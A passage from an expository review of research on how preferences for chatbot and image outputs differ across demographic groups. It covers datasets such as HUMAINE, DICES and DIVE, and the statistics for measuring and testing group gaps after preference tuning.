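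Zhang and colleagues then collected real choices between deliberately different answers. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, raters saw three contrasting answers and one default answer from Llama. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups without differences in topic affecting the results. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to separate individual tastes from group tastes.

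The answers in Community Alignment, however, are deliberately different from one another. If people rarely see such different answers in everyday use, the dataset will show a larger gap between groups than they experience. It is better for finding out whether groups want different things than for estimating how often a particular chatbot disappoints one group.

### Age and the ranking of chatbots

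*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compares 28 models using HUMAINE, the largest of these projects by number of people, with 23,404 participants from the US and the UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style. The researchers compared participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but not by sex.

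To separate these characteristics, they extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for the groups each participant belongs to:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\eta$ is model A's lead over model B for this participant, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The lead is the difference between the two models' overall skill, plus separate adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. If $\nu$ is 0.22 and A's lead is 0.3, A wins 58% of comparisons, B wins 32%, and the rest are ties. If older people's adjustment lowers the lead to −0.1, A wins 41% of their comparisons and B wins 50%, so the ranking reverses.

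The statistical model estimates all the adjustments together. If young people are more often Democrats, for instance, this can help show whether a preference is associated with age or with party. The model also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the data clearly support it, so that a few odd choices in one group don't produce an extreme ranking.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among 18- to 34-year-olds in the US and second among those in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people also declared ties slightly more often, in 12.5% of their comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

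Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. If five models each win about half their comparisons, a group that likes one of them one percentage point more may move it from fifth place to first. An average shift of 2.8 places therefore doesn't measure how many more young than old people would choose a given model. Participants also picked their own topics, so some of the age difference may come from what they asked about.

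The three researchers work at Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, and their conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences is good for its business. That is a reason to seek outside confirmation, which is possible because the company has published the data. The ranking, led by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, covers only models available at the time. Newer models have since replaced many of them, and age may matter more or less when people compare the replacements.

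In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, an outside team (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the HUMAINE data to look for a mix of models that would serve every ethnic group reasonably well. Such a mix gives each user a model at random, with fixed probabilities. The mix that did best on everyone's votes combined left some groups with lower win rates than others. Mixes chosen to protect the worst-served group raised that group's win rate on votes held back for testing, and slightly lowered the win rate of the best-served group. So the ethnic differences in HUMAINE, although smaller than the age differences, are large enough to affect which models a provider should offer.

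HUMAINE provides little evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations seldom raise a safety problem, so researchers who want to study disagreement about safety need to start from conversations that do.

### Many people judging the same conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a list of questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". Because raters judged one reply instead of choosing between two, DICES isn't a preference dataset in the strict sense.

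The dataset has two parts. In the first, 173 raters in the US and India judged 990 conversations, which received 60 to 70 ratings each. In the second, 123 raters in the US all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them for careless work, which left 104 raters and 36,400 ratings. Both parts have many more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. Raters reported their own demographics after finishing the task and could decline to answer any question.

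All the raters in the second part saw the same conversations, so differences in topic can't explain a gap between groups. But there were only 104 raters, including 23 Black people, 25 white people and 27 people from Generation X or older. Two or three unusually strict people could noticeably raise a group's average, even though each rater gave 350 verdicts.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the US explains the racial gap.

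To see whether such gaps were typical, they fitted a multilevel model to the verdicts of 252 raters on all 1,340 conversations. The model estimates how strict each rater is, how alarming each conversation is, and any effect of the rater's group. This way, one strict person's 350 verdicts don't count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of race. In this model, race alone had no clear overall effect. Women and men probably differed somewhat, but the data could not show whether the difference was large.

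These results are compatible with the lynching example, because most conversations aren't about anything so closely tied to one group's history. If Black and white raters differed by 34 points on 5% of conversations and agreed on the rest, the average gap would be only 1.7 points. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.

Grouping raters by more than one characteristic showed clearer differences. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender. Treating "Asian women" as one group would have obscured this difference. But these estimates rest on few people, because the whole dataset has 24 raters labelled Asian and 46 labelled South Asian, including men.

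Age had a strong effect in the same analysis, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" verdicts according to the description of a chart. The finding can't be used to predict how older people will judge a chatbot until someone checks the data to see which is correct.

### From a group average to one person

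Suppose 60% of group X and 50% of group Y choose answer A over answer B, with 1,000 people in each group. That difference is far too large to put down to chance, but knowing a person's group wouldn't help you guess their choice. If you don't know the group, your best guess is always A, which is right 55% of the time. If you do know it, A is still the best guess for members of X and is right 60% of the time, while either guess is right 50% of the time for members of Y. Your average is still 55%.

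The label does help slightly if you state a probability instead of a single guess, because you can say 60% for one group and 50% for the other instead of 55% for everyone. Group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in choices (0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45)), and the other 99% is variation among people with the same label.

The ecological fallacy is treating a fact about a group's average as a fact about its members. Here, that would mean giving A to a member of X because "people in X prefer A", although 40% of them don't. The reverse mistake is to conclude that the groups don't really differ because knowing a user's group barely helps predict their choice. If each group has a million users, 100,000 more people in X than in Y want A. That difference matters a lot to a company choosing one answer for everyone, even if it hardly helps to guess what the next user wants.

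A person's past choices can be much more informative than their group label. Group X's 60% could come from 600 people who always want A and 400 who never do. One earlier choice would then be enough to predict a member's next choice, and the label would add nothing. The 60% could also come from 1,000 people who each pick A six times out of ten, in which case neither the label nor one earlier choice would help much. Real data are needed to find out which case is closer to the truth.

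Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, studied group differences using 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people in the US of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a language model with a separate final layer for each rater, which learned that rater's habits. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group. They grouped raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, but not by race.

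Adding the real groups brought no statistically significant improvement. Because a larger model may improve simply by being larger, the researchers also shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes as a control, and these did about as well. For women, the score for predicting individual judgements was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order.

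This experiment shows that once a model has learned from a person's own judgements, knowing their gender or age adds little. It doesn't show that demographics are irrelevant to what people find toxic, because those judgements would already include any habit the person shared with a group. A demographic label would be most useful when a provider has a new user and no record of their judgements.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested new people. They combined five earlier datasets into DEMO, which has 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the US. The raters had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, and the safety ratings came from the smaller part of DICES. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, from the text and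 an identification number for the person, or from all of this information together.

For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little. Each person's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. For people with no ratings in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. A general pattern such as "older people rate emails as more polite" should have improved the predictions for these new people, although their identification numbers could not.

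The small improvement for familiar people was misleading. The researchers compared raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with raters whose combination was common. The gains were largest for the unique raters, with no consistent gain for the others. If only one woman in her early sixties has a particular race and level of education, her profile identifies her much as a name would, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about older women. In a study that tests a method only on familiar raters, this could easily look like knowledge about groups.

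The results may be weak partly because there was little to learn. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings in several datasets, including three of theirs. Differences between groups could therefore be real but too small for a model to use. They also cite a contrary 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and raters' identification numbers made them worse. The usefulness of a label therefore depends on the task and on how the model uses it.

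Neither Orlikowski study involved choosing between two chatbot answers, and demographic labels might be more useful for predicting preferences about topics such as religion or retirement. But the studies are a good reason to doubt any method that assigns a preference to a person from age, sex and race alone.

### When the subject concerns the group

The strongest case for demographic labels comes from material that affects some groups more than others. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of judgements about AI-generated images. They recruited people from 30 groups, covering every combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, and ended up with 637 reliable raters. Each rater judged about 50 of 1,000 images, together with their prompts, and separately scored how harmful each was to them and how harmful others would find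 it.

The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. If you pick a woman's and a man's score for harm to themselves at random, the woman's is higher with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and white raters, at 0.57. When people judged what others would find harmful, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so people from different groups agreed more about other people's reactions than about their own.

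Age made almost no difference in DIVE, where the probability that a member of Generation Z gave a higher score than a member of Generation X was 0.503. HUMAINE found the opposite pattern, with age mattering most and ethnicity least. The two studies divide people by age differently, and DIVE's oldest group starts at 44. Their tasks also have little in common, since HUMAINE's participants judged which chatbot was more useful and DIVE's judged which images were harmful. Finding no age gap in one kind of judgement therefore doesn't mean there is none in another.

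Rastogi and colleagues also argue that broad groups hide agreement within narrower ones. They divided how much members of a group agreed with each other by how much they agreed with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole, but 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials. Of all the groups they report, only Black Generation Z raters, Black millennials and Black raters overall had results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A high ratio can also occur when agreement is low. Agreement among all raters was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a group with agreement of 0.28 among its members and 0.20 with everyone else would score 1.4.

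Rastogi and colleagues chose their images from a larger collection that trained safety raters had already judged, giving priority to images that had split those raters most evenly. This is sensible for studying disagreement, but the results may not apply to the images people usually see.

They also asked Gemma, a small Google model, to score the images as a member of each group. Its scores correlated weakly with people's scores when the prompt named a group (0.23) and almost not at all when it didn't (0.02). The improvement was similar for every group, and the comparison was only with a prompt that named no group, so this doesn't establish that the labels carry useful information. A prompt that named the wrong group, like the random groups in the toxicity study, would show whether the right label made the difference.

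The most practical result comes from Rastogi and colleagues' simulation of how companies check images. Safety teams often average the scores of three to five raters, so the simulation repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Out of 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panels usually passed as safe. Panels of white raters usually passed 17 that the others flagged. These are only about 4 to 6% of the images, and the differences wouldn't help predict how a particular Black or white rater will judge the next one. But a company whose raters all came from one group would keep making the same mistakes, even if it hired more raters from that group.

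## How is a method scored for each group, and when is a gap real?

To score a tuning method by group, researchers use it to tune a model, then test the model on choices from each group that they kept out of the training data. The scores nearly always differ between groups. How much a difference means depends on what the score measures, how much each group's members agree with each other, and how many people made the choices.

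### Win rates, gains and the worst-off group

Researchers can work out a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins, for each group separately. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which makes the win rate of group $g$

$$W_g = \frac{\text{wins}_g + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}_g}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of comparisons the group made. With 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 60%. Without the ties it would be 62.5%. Ties pull a win rate towards 50%, so a group that declares more of them, as older people did in HUMAINE, can seem to have weaker preferences than a group that always picks a winner.

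A win rate against the untuned model measures how often a group prefers the tuned model's answers, not whether the group likes them. People who disliked everything the untuned model wrote might choose the tuned model 90% of the time and still be badly served.

The alignment gain compares a score before and after tuning:

$$G_g = S_g(\text{tuned}) - S_g(\text{untuned})$$

Here $S_g$ can be any score for group $g$, such as the percentage of its choices that the model matches. Gains and final scores can point in different directions, as in this invented example:

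| | Untuned | Tuned | Gain | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 37.5% |
| Group Y | 50% | 68% | 18 points | 36% |

Group Y gains more but still ends 7 points lower than Group X. The tuning removes a slightly larger share of the model's original misses for Group X. All of these figures are correct, so a claim that a method benefits two groups equally means little unless we know which measure it refers to.

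Final scores don't show where each group started, and tuning can reverse which group scores higher. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four models separately for 13 groups of Americans. Before tuning, the models matched men's most common survey answers slightly more often than women's (41% against 39%). Afterwards, the models tuned for men matched 44% of men's answers, and the models tuned for women matched 48% of women's.

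The worst-group score is the lowest score of any group, which is 68% for the tuned model in the table. It suits a developer who wants to guarantee every group a minimum, but it doesn't reflect the other groups' scores. A method that raised group Y from 68% to 69% by lowering group X from 75% to 69% would count as an improvement. Khalaf and colleagues use a stricter version, the lowest win rate that a mix of models achieves in any group against any opponent. That score can't exceed 50%, because the opponent could be the same mix, so 48% would be close to the maximum.

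Small groups also make the worst-group score look worse than it is. Suppose ten groups would each score 60% if we had unlimited data, but we have only 50 choices from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 49% on average. Researchers can avoid this by using half the data to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to score it.

### Comparing answers with a whole group's answers

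Survey data call for different measures, because they show how a group's answers spread across several options. The simplest is the match to the group's most common answer:

$$M_g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's top answer to } q = \text{group } g\text{'s most common answer to } q\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is the number of questions. Zhao and colleagues turned survey questions into chat messages and had a language model write replies in favour of each option. A model's top answer was the option whose replies it assigned the highest probability, after adjusting for length. The researchers left out any question that 30 or fewer members of a group had answered, because the most common answer in a small sample may be due to chance.

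This measure treats a group that splits 51–49 the same as one that splits 95–5. An average rating can also hide disagreement within a group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment that eight people rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the women disagreed much more than the men.

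The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It treats each set of ratings as piles of earth along the scale, and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one set of piles into the other. For a scale with $K$ points, the distance and the similarity score based on it are

$$EMD(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right| \qquad s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{EMD(p,q)}{K-1}$$

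Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of ratings at point $j$, and the inner sums are running totals of those shares. At the first four points, the totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The absolute differences add up to 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers usually compare a model's predicted ratings with a group's real ones in the same way.

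The score depends partly on how many people rated each text. Suppose half of a group would choose the first point on the scale and half the second, and a model predicts exactly that. If thousands of members rate the text, the similarity is 1. If only one does, the group's only rating falls on one point and the similarity is 0.875, although the prediction is perfect. A minority group with fewer raters per text could therefore seem worse served by the same model. To avoid this, Occhipinti and colleagues repeat their comparisons with equal numbers of raters. They also check them against the groups' most common answers.

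### Did the model learn about this group?

A model tuned for one group may score better with that group just because tuning made it favour generally popular answers. Zhao and colleagues check for this using only questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. They count how often the model tuned for group X picks X's most common answer, and how often the model tuned for group Y picks it.

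Suppose the untuned model picks group X's answer 30% of the time, and tuning on X's preferences raises that to 45%. If tuning on group Y's preferences raises it to 43%, almost all of the gain comes from something the two kinds of tuning share. If tuning on Y's preferences lowers it to 28% instead, the model tuned on X's preferences has learned something particular to X. Zhao and colleagues' DPO models mostly passed this check of a group's own model against another group's.

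Comparing two models on the same group's answers is a better test than comparing one model across two groups, because one group's answers may be easier for any model to match. If group X's answers are easier to match than group Y's, X's model could match X better than Y without having learned anything about X.

Passing the check doesn't show that the demographic label matters much, because two groups formed at random would also differ on some questions, and models tuned on their answers would learn those differences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work use random groups as a control.

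### The agreement ceiling

A model that gives everyone in a group the same answer can't please members who want different things. The best it can do is to give the most popular answer to every question, and the share of members who choose that answer, averaged over questions, is the agreement ceiling:

$$C_g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \max_a \, p_g(a \mid q)$$

Here $p_g(a \mid q)$ is the share of group $g$ that chooses answer $a$ to question $q$. If 85% of group X and 65% of group Y choose their group's most common answer, a single answer can match at most 85% of X and 65% of Y, and these shares are the groups' ceilings. Even a model that gives each group its most common answer leaves a 20-point gap. A single-answer method could close that gap only by serving X worse, so the gap isn't evidence that the method neglects Y.

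The ceiling also limits gains. If the untuned model matches half of each group's choices, the largest possible gain is 35 points for X and 15 for Y. A perfect single-answer method would then fail the equal-gain standard that Berber and Oğuztüzün propose.

Dividing each score by its ceiling can mislead because it ignores chance. Scores of 68% for X and 52% for Y are both 80% of their ceilings, which are 85% and 65%. But if every question has two answers, a coin flip scores 50%, so the model has achieved 18 of the 35 points available above chance for X and only 2 of the 15 for Y. Reporting each score next to its ceiling and the chance level is safer than combining them into one ratio.

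The ceiling applies to matching individual people's choices. A model that always picks each group's most common answer gets a perfect score on the most-common-answer measure for both X and Y, even though it gives 35% of Y an answer they didn't choose. A model that learns from each person's earlier choices can exceed the ceiling because it can give different answers to people in the same group.

Estimating the ceiling takes more than a few raters per question, because a small sample can make a group look more united than it is. If a group is evenly split between two answers and three members answer each question, the majority choice will have an average share of 75%, because three people can't split evenly. To avoid this, researchers can use some members' answers to find the majority choice and other members' answers to measure how many people share it.

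Some evidence suggests that agreement matters in practice. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models with about 220,000 human ratings of offensive language from five datasets. The models matched a person's rating more often when that person's ratings were close to the average for their gender or ethnic group. This fits the idea of a ceiling but doesn't isolate its effect, because people who rate close to their group's average often rate close to the overall average too.

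### How much of a gap could be chance?

If we asked different members of the same groups, we would get slightly different scores. For two groups whose scores are shares $p_X$ and $p_Y$ of $n_X$ and $n_Y$ independent choices, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p_X(1-p_X)}{n_X} + \frac{p_Y(1-p_Y)}{n_Y}}$$

With 100 choices per group and scores near 60%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 14 points either way. An observed gap of 10 points could reflect a true gap anywhere from 24 points to 4 points in the other direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 choices per group, and 2 points would take about 4,600.

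Gains are harder to measure than scores, because each gain is the difference between two scores. If researchers used a fresh set of 100 choices for every score, the margin of error on the gap between two gains would be about 19 points. Testing the tuned and untuned models on the same choices usually reduces that margin, because a question that is hard for both models lowers both scores and cancels out in the gain.

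Splitting a sample by several attributes leaves few people in each group. Three age groups, two sexes and four races make 24 cells, so a sample of 300 people has an average of 12.5 per cell. If each person makes one choice, the margin of error on the difference between two such cells is about 38 percentage points. Real cells also vary in size, so some would be nearly empty, like the cell for Black women aged 65 or over in PRISM.

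Even HUMAINE has few comparisons per model when divided this way. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of 22 demographic strata, but these are spread across 28 models. In the smallest stratum, an average model appears in only 132 comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of about 8 points on its win rate. Petrova and colleagues fit all the groups together, so their estimate of each model's overall skill uses the whole dataset.

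These margins assume that every choice is independent, which is rarely true when one person makes many of them. A strict rater is strict every time. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between two choices by the same person. If each person makes $m$ choices, $n$ choices carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 20 people in each group make 50 choices each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The 1,000 choices are worth about 170, and the margin on the gap is about 10 points, not the 4 points that the formula for independent choices would give. With only 20 people, no number of extra choices could be worth more than 200 independent ones. Recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people again.

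The choice of test questions and the training run add uncertainty too. Zhao and colleagues resampled their test questions 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap between groups each time. Women gained 6.3 points more than men, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.9, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few particular questions. But they trained each model only once, so the interval doesn't show how much the gap would vary between training runs. The same gap appeared in all four base models, which is reassuring but doesn't fully replace repeated runs.

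Their comparison by education shows why finding no significant gap doesn't mean there is no gap. College graduates gained 1.2 points more than people with a high-school education or less, with an interval from −3.4 to 5.9. The average gain from tuning across all groups was about 7 points, so the educational gap could be nearly as large as that gain. To claim that two groups benefit equally, researchers should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then show that the entire interval lies within that limit in either direction.

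Adding synthetic personas can make an interval very narrow without bringing it closer to the true figure. Suppose 40% of real older women prefer answer A, but a language model playing older women picks it 60% of the time. With 100 independent personas, the result is 60% plus or minus 10 points. With 10,000, it is 60% plus or minus 1 point, which excludes the true figure even more firmly. We learn more about the simulator from the extra personas, but nothing new about older women. The same applies to the regressions that Berber and Oğuztüzün ran on their villagers' choices. Simulated choices can help researchers estimate what people want if they also have real people's choices about the same answers and use those to correct the simulator. The correction then depends on the size of the real sample.

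### Searching through many gaps

Researchers who compare enough groups will find a gap somewhere. The 24 cells above form 276 pairs. If no two cells really differed, testing each pair at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 14 of them.

Alipour and colleagues correct for making many comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It sorts the comparisons by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. With 276 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/276, or about 0.0002, to count as significant. If it passes, the next must be below 0.05/275, and so on until one fails. Real but modest gaps often fail too, so it is better to choose a few important comparisons before looking at the data.

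Another safeguard is to shuffle the group labels among the raters many times and recalculate the gap each time. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the observed one, the observed gap is weak evidence that the groups differ. All of a rater's choices should get the same label in each shuffle. Otherwise, the test treats one strict rater's choices as if they came from many independent people.

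Repeating the analysis on other data is a more demanding test than either. Alipour and colleagues found that both language models agreed more with women's ratings than with men's in four of their five datasets, but less in the fifth. The models agreed more with Hispanic than with white raters in one dataset and less in two others. When the researchers averaged each group's ratings, the only consistent gap was lower agreement with Black raters than with white ones. Someone using only one dataset could have confidently reported several of the inconsistent gaps.

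### When another difference explains the gap

A real gap between racial groups can come mostly from another difference between them, such as age. Suppose older people choose answer A 70% of the time and younger people 50%, whatever their race. If 40% of the white raters and 20% of the Black raters are older, white raters will choose A 58% of the time and Black raters 54%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from age. Differences in education can also produce a gap, as can differences in topic when people choose what to ask about.

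Comparing people of the same age can separate the effects of age and race, as can fitting a statistical model that includes both, which Petrova and colleagues did. Their model adds an adjustment for age to one for race, so it can't represent a preference that only older Black people have. It also leaves out education, so an educational difference could still appear as an age difference.

A developer who wants to know which users are unhappy should look at the unadjusted gap. If Black users are worse served because they are younger on average, adjusting for age would shrink the gap, but they are still worse served. The adjusted gap is more useful for deciding what to fix.

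Alipour and colleagues measured how much such other factors matter, using a statistical model of when a language model would match a person's rating. When the statistical model included only the rater's gender and ethnicity, with allowances for differences between datasets, its pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no explanatory power, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the text, how strict the rater was, and how close the rater was to their group's average. Part of this increase was inevitable, because the researchers calculated all three factors from the same ratings that the language model's output was compared with. The low first figure is still a good reason to check other explanations before attributing a poor match to someone's race or gender.

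### Testing the test with planted differences

Margins of error don't capture some mistakes. For example, an LLM judge might fail to detect what a group likes, or a training method might erase a difference that was present in the data. Researchers can look for such mistakes by creating simulated raters with known differences in preferences, running the whole procedure on them, and checking whether it detects those differences.

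Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, did this for a method that tries to stop a model from learning its raters' biases. They took 7,177 pairs of answers and signed most of them with first names that earlier research had linked to women or men and to Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters then voted, four on each pair, according to this rule:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\left(q + \theta_k\left[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)\right]\right)$$

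Here $q$ is how much better answer $y_1$ is than the other answer, and $\delta(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ has, for example, a Black-coded name and 0 otherwise. Rater $k$'s leaning towards such names is $\theta_k$. There were three classes of 20 raters each, with average leanings towards Black-coded names of 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11. If two answers were identical except for the name, raters with those leanings would pick the one with the Black-coded name 93%, 42% and 75% of the time.

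BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) adds a bias term to the DPO loss so that training can attribute a vote to the rater's preference for certain names instead of the quality of the answer. When each rater had a separate bias term, the learned biases had a correlation with the planted ones of 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names. In a control run, Ferrara and colleagues assigned the votes to raters at random, and the correlations fell to 0.12 and −0.16. The control matters as much as the main result because a test that also finds differences where none exist can't show which gaps are real.

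But a correlation shows only that the order is right. The learned class averages for race-coded names were 1.90, −0.22 and 0.83, so the largest gap between classes was estimated at 2.12 when it should have been 2.96, which understates it by more than a quarter.

The planted leanings also provide a ceiling on accuracy. Because the simulated votes include some chance, even a predictor that knew every leaning got only 75% of the votes right on pairs with different race-coded names. A version of BA-DPO with one leaning for all raters got 65% right overall, but only 50% for the class that leaned the other way, which is no better than guessing. The ceiling for that class was 69%.

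Ferrara and colleagues also proved that researchers can't detect a leaning from votes if all raters share it. If we add 1 to everyone's leaning towards a name and subtract 1 from the quality of every answer signed with it, the probability of every vote stays the same. Likewise, if all groups prefer long answers, we can't tell from their choices whether length is a merit or a shared bias. We can tell whether one group likes long answers more than another does, as long as shared comparisons link the raters. *PERSONA* has no such links because each persona has its own rewritten answers, so researchers would need extra assumptions about which answers are better.

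One check shows how easily the choice of measure can create a gap. The untuned model was built to favour no group of names, and its probabilities were nearly balanced, at 52% for Black-coded names. Yet 79% of the signed answers it wrote had Black-coded names, because many of those names begin with the same few word fragments and the usual way of generating text favours common beginnings. Users would see the 79%, but the raters didn't cause it, since they hadn't voted yet.

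This was a fairly easy test, because Ferrara and colleagues generated the votes with the same equation that their method fits, and real people may not follow that equation. The leanings are towards names in the answers, so the three classes don't represent women, men or any racial group. The researchers say the data don't measure human prejudice.

A similar check for a demographic dataset would give two simulated groups preferences that differ by a known amount, then count how often the full procedure reports the gap. If the gap is 10 percentage points and each group supplies 100 independent choices, an ordinary significance test will detect it only about three times in ten. A finding of "no gap" from a test that size is therefore very weak evidence that the groups have the same preferences.

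## Does training on everyone's preferences help some groups more?

Berber and Oğuztüzün ran the most direct test of this question. They tuned one model on the pooled preferences of 5,000 villagers, all supplied by a language model, and measured how much better the tuned model matched each villager. The gain clearly varied with the type of problem and very slightly with education, but age and income had no statistically significant effect. Tests on real people's choices are less direct, and their results differ on which groups do worse.

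### How the 10th Village works

Their dataset, the 10th Village, gives every villager the same ten everyday problems, adapted from a psychological questionnaire about daily hassles. The researchers class five as financial or work problems, such as losing a job, and five as social problems, such as being alone without friends. The division is rough, since "Need social assistance" counts as a social problem although people usually need it because they are short of money.

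For each villager and problem, a language model read the villager's profile and wrote a short thought in character. It then rated from 1 to 5 how much the problem bothered the villager, and wrote one option the villager would choose and one the villager would reject. The villagers didn't choose between answers offered by a chatbot. As in *PERSONA*, each villager has a different pair of options for the same problem.

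Berber and Oğuztüzün tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on all 50,000 pairs with DPO. The untuned and tuned models then answered the ten problems, and a compressed copy of the untuned model acted as LLM judge. The judge received a villager's profile, the villager's chosen answer and a model's answer, and scored how well the two answers matched from 0 to 1, where 0.4–0.6 means a partial match and 0.7–0.9 a strong one.

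The judge compared the models' answers with the same chosen answers used for training. The alignment gain therefore measures how well the model learned those answers, and may not carry over to new problems. Llama 3 also generated the preferences, was trained on them and scored the result, so its mistakes about a group could go unnoticed, as GPT-4's could in *PERSONA*.

### How large are the gaps?

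Berber and Oğuztüzün used a linear regression to predict each of the 50,000 gains from the type of problem and the villager's job, age, income and education. Education has nine levels, from no schooling beyond 8th grade to a doctorate. Their equations mark the variables that the regression treats as separate categories, and education isn't one of them. It enters as a single number, so the reported coefficient of 0.0008 is the effect of going up one level. If the levels are numbered consecutively, the effect across the whole range is eight times as large:

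| Difference between villagers or problems | Coefficient | Steps | Effect across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social instead of financial problem | −0.075 | 1 | −0.075 |
| Education, all problems | 0.0008 | 8 | 0.006 |
| Education, social problems only | 0.0019 | 8 | 0.015 |
| Education, financial problems only | 0.00001 | 8 | 0.0001 |
| Age, all problems | −0.0003 | 5 | −0.0015 |

If the judge scores in tenths, an effect of 0.006 means about six in every 100 answers score 0.1 higher for villagers with a doctorate than for those with the least schooling. For social problems alone, the figure is about 15 in 100. Even if real people showed the same difference, they would be unlikely to notice it.

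The education effect is still highly significant (p < .001), because significance depends on an effect's size relative to its standard error, the typical error from chance. The coefficient of 0.0008 is nearly four times its standard error of about 0.0002. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so with 50 villagers instead of 5,000, the standard error would be about 0.002 and the same coefficient would be indistinguishable from noise. The type of problem accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in gains, and education for about 0.03%.

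Because the sample is large, finding no age effect is also informative, at least about the villagers. The 95% interval for the effect across the full age range runs from about −0.004 to 0.001, which rules out an age gap large enough to matter in this simulation. Another regression, which added personality traits and how much each problem bothered the villager, did find a significant age effect in favour of younger villagers (p = .010), but it was also smaller than 0.01 across the full range.

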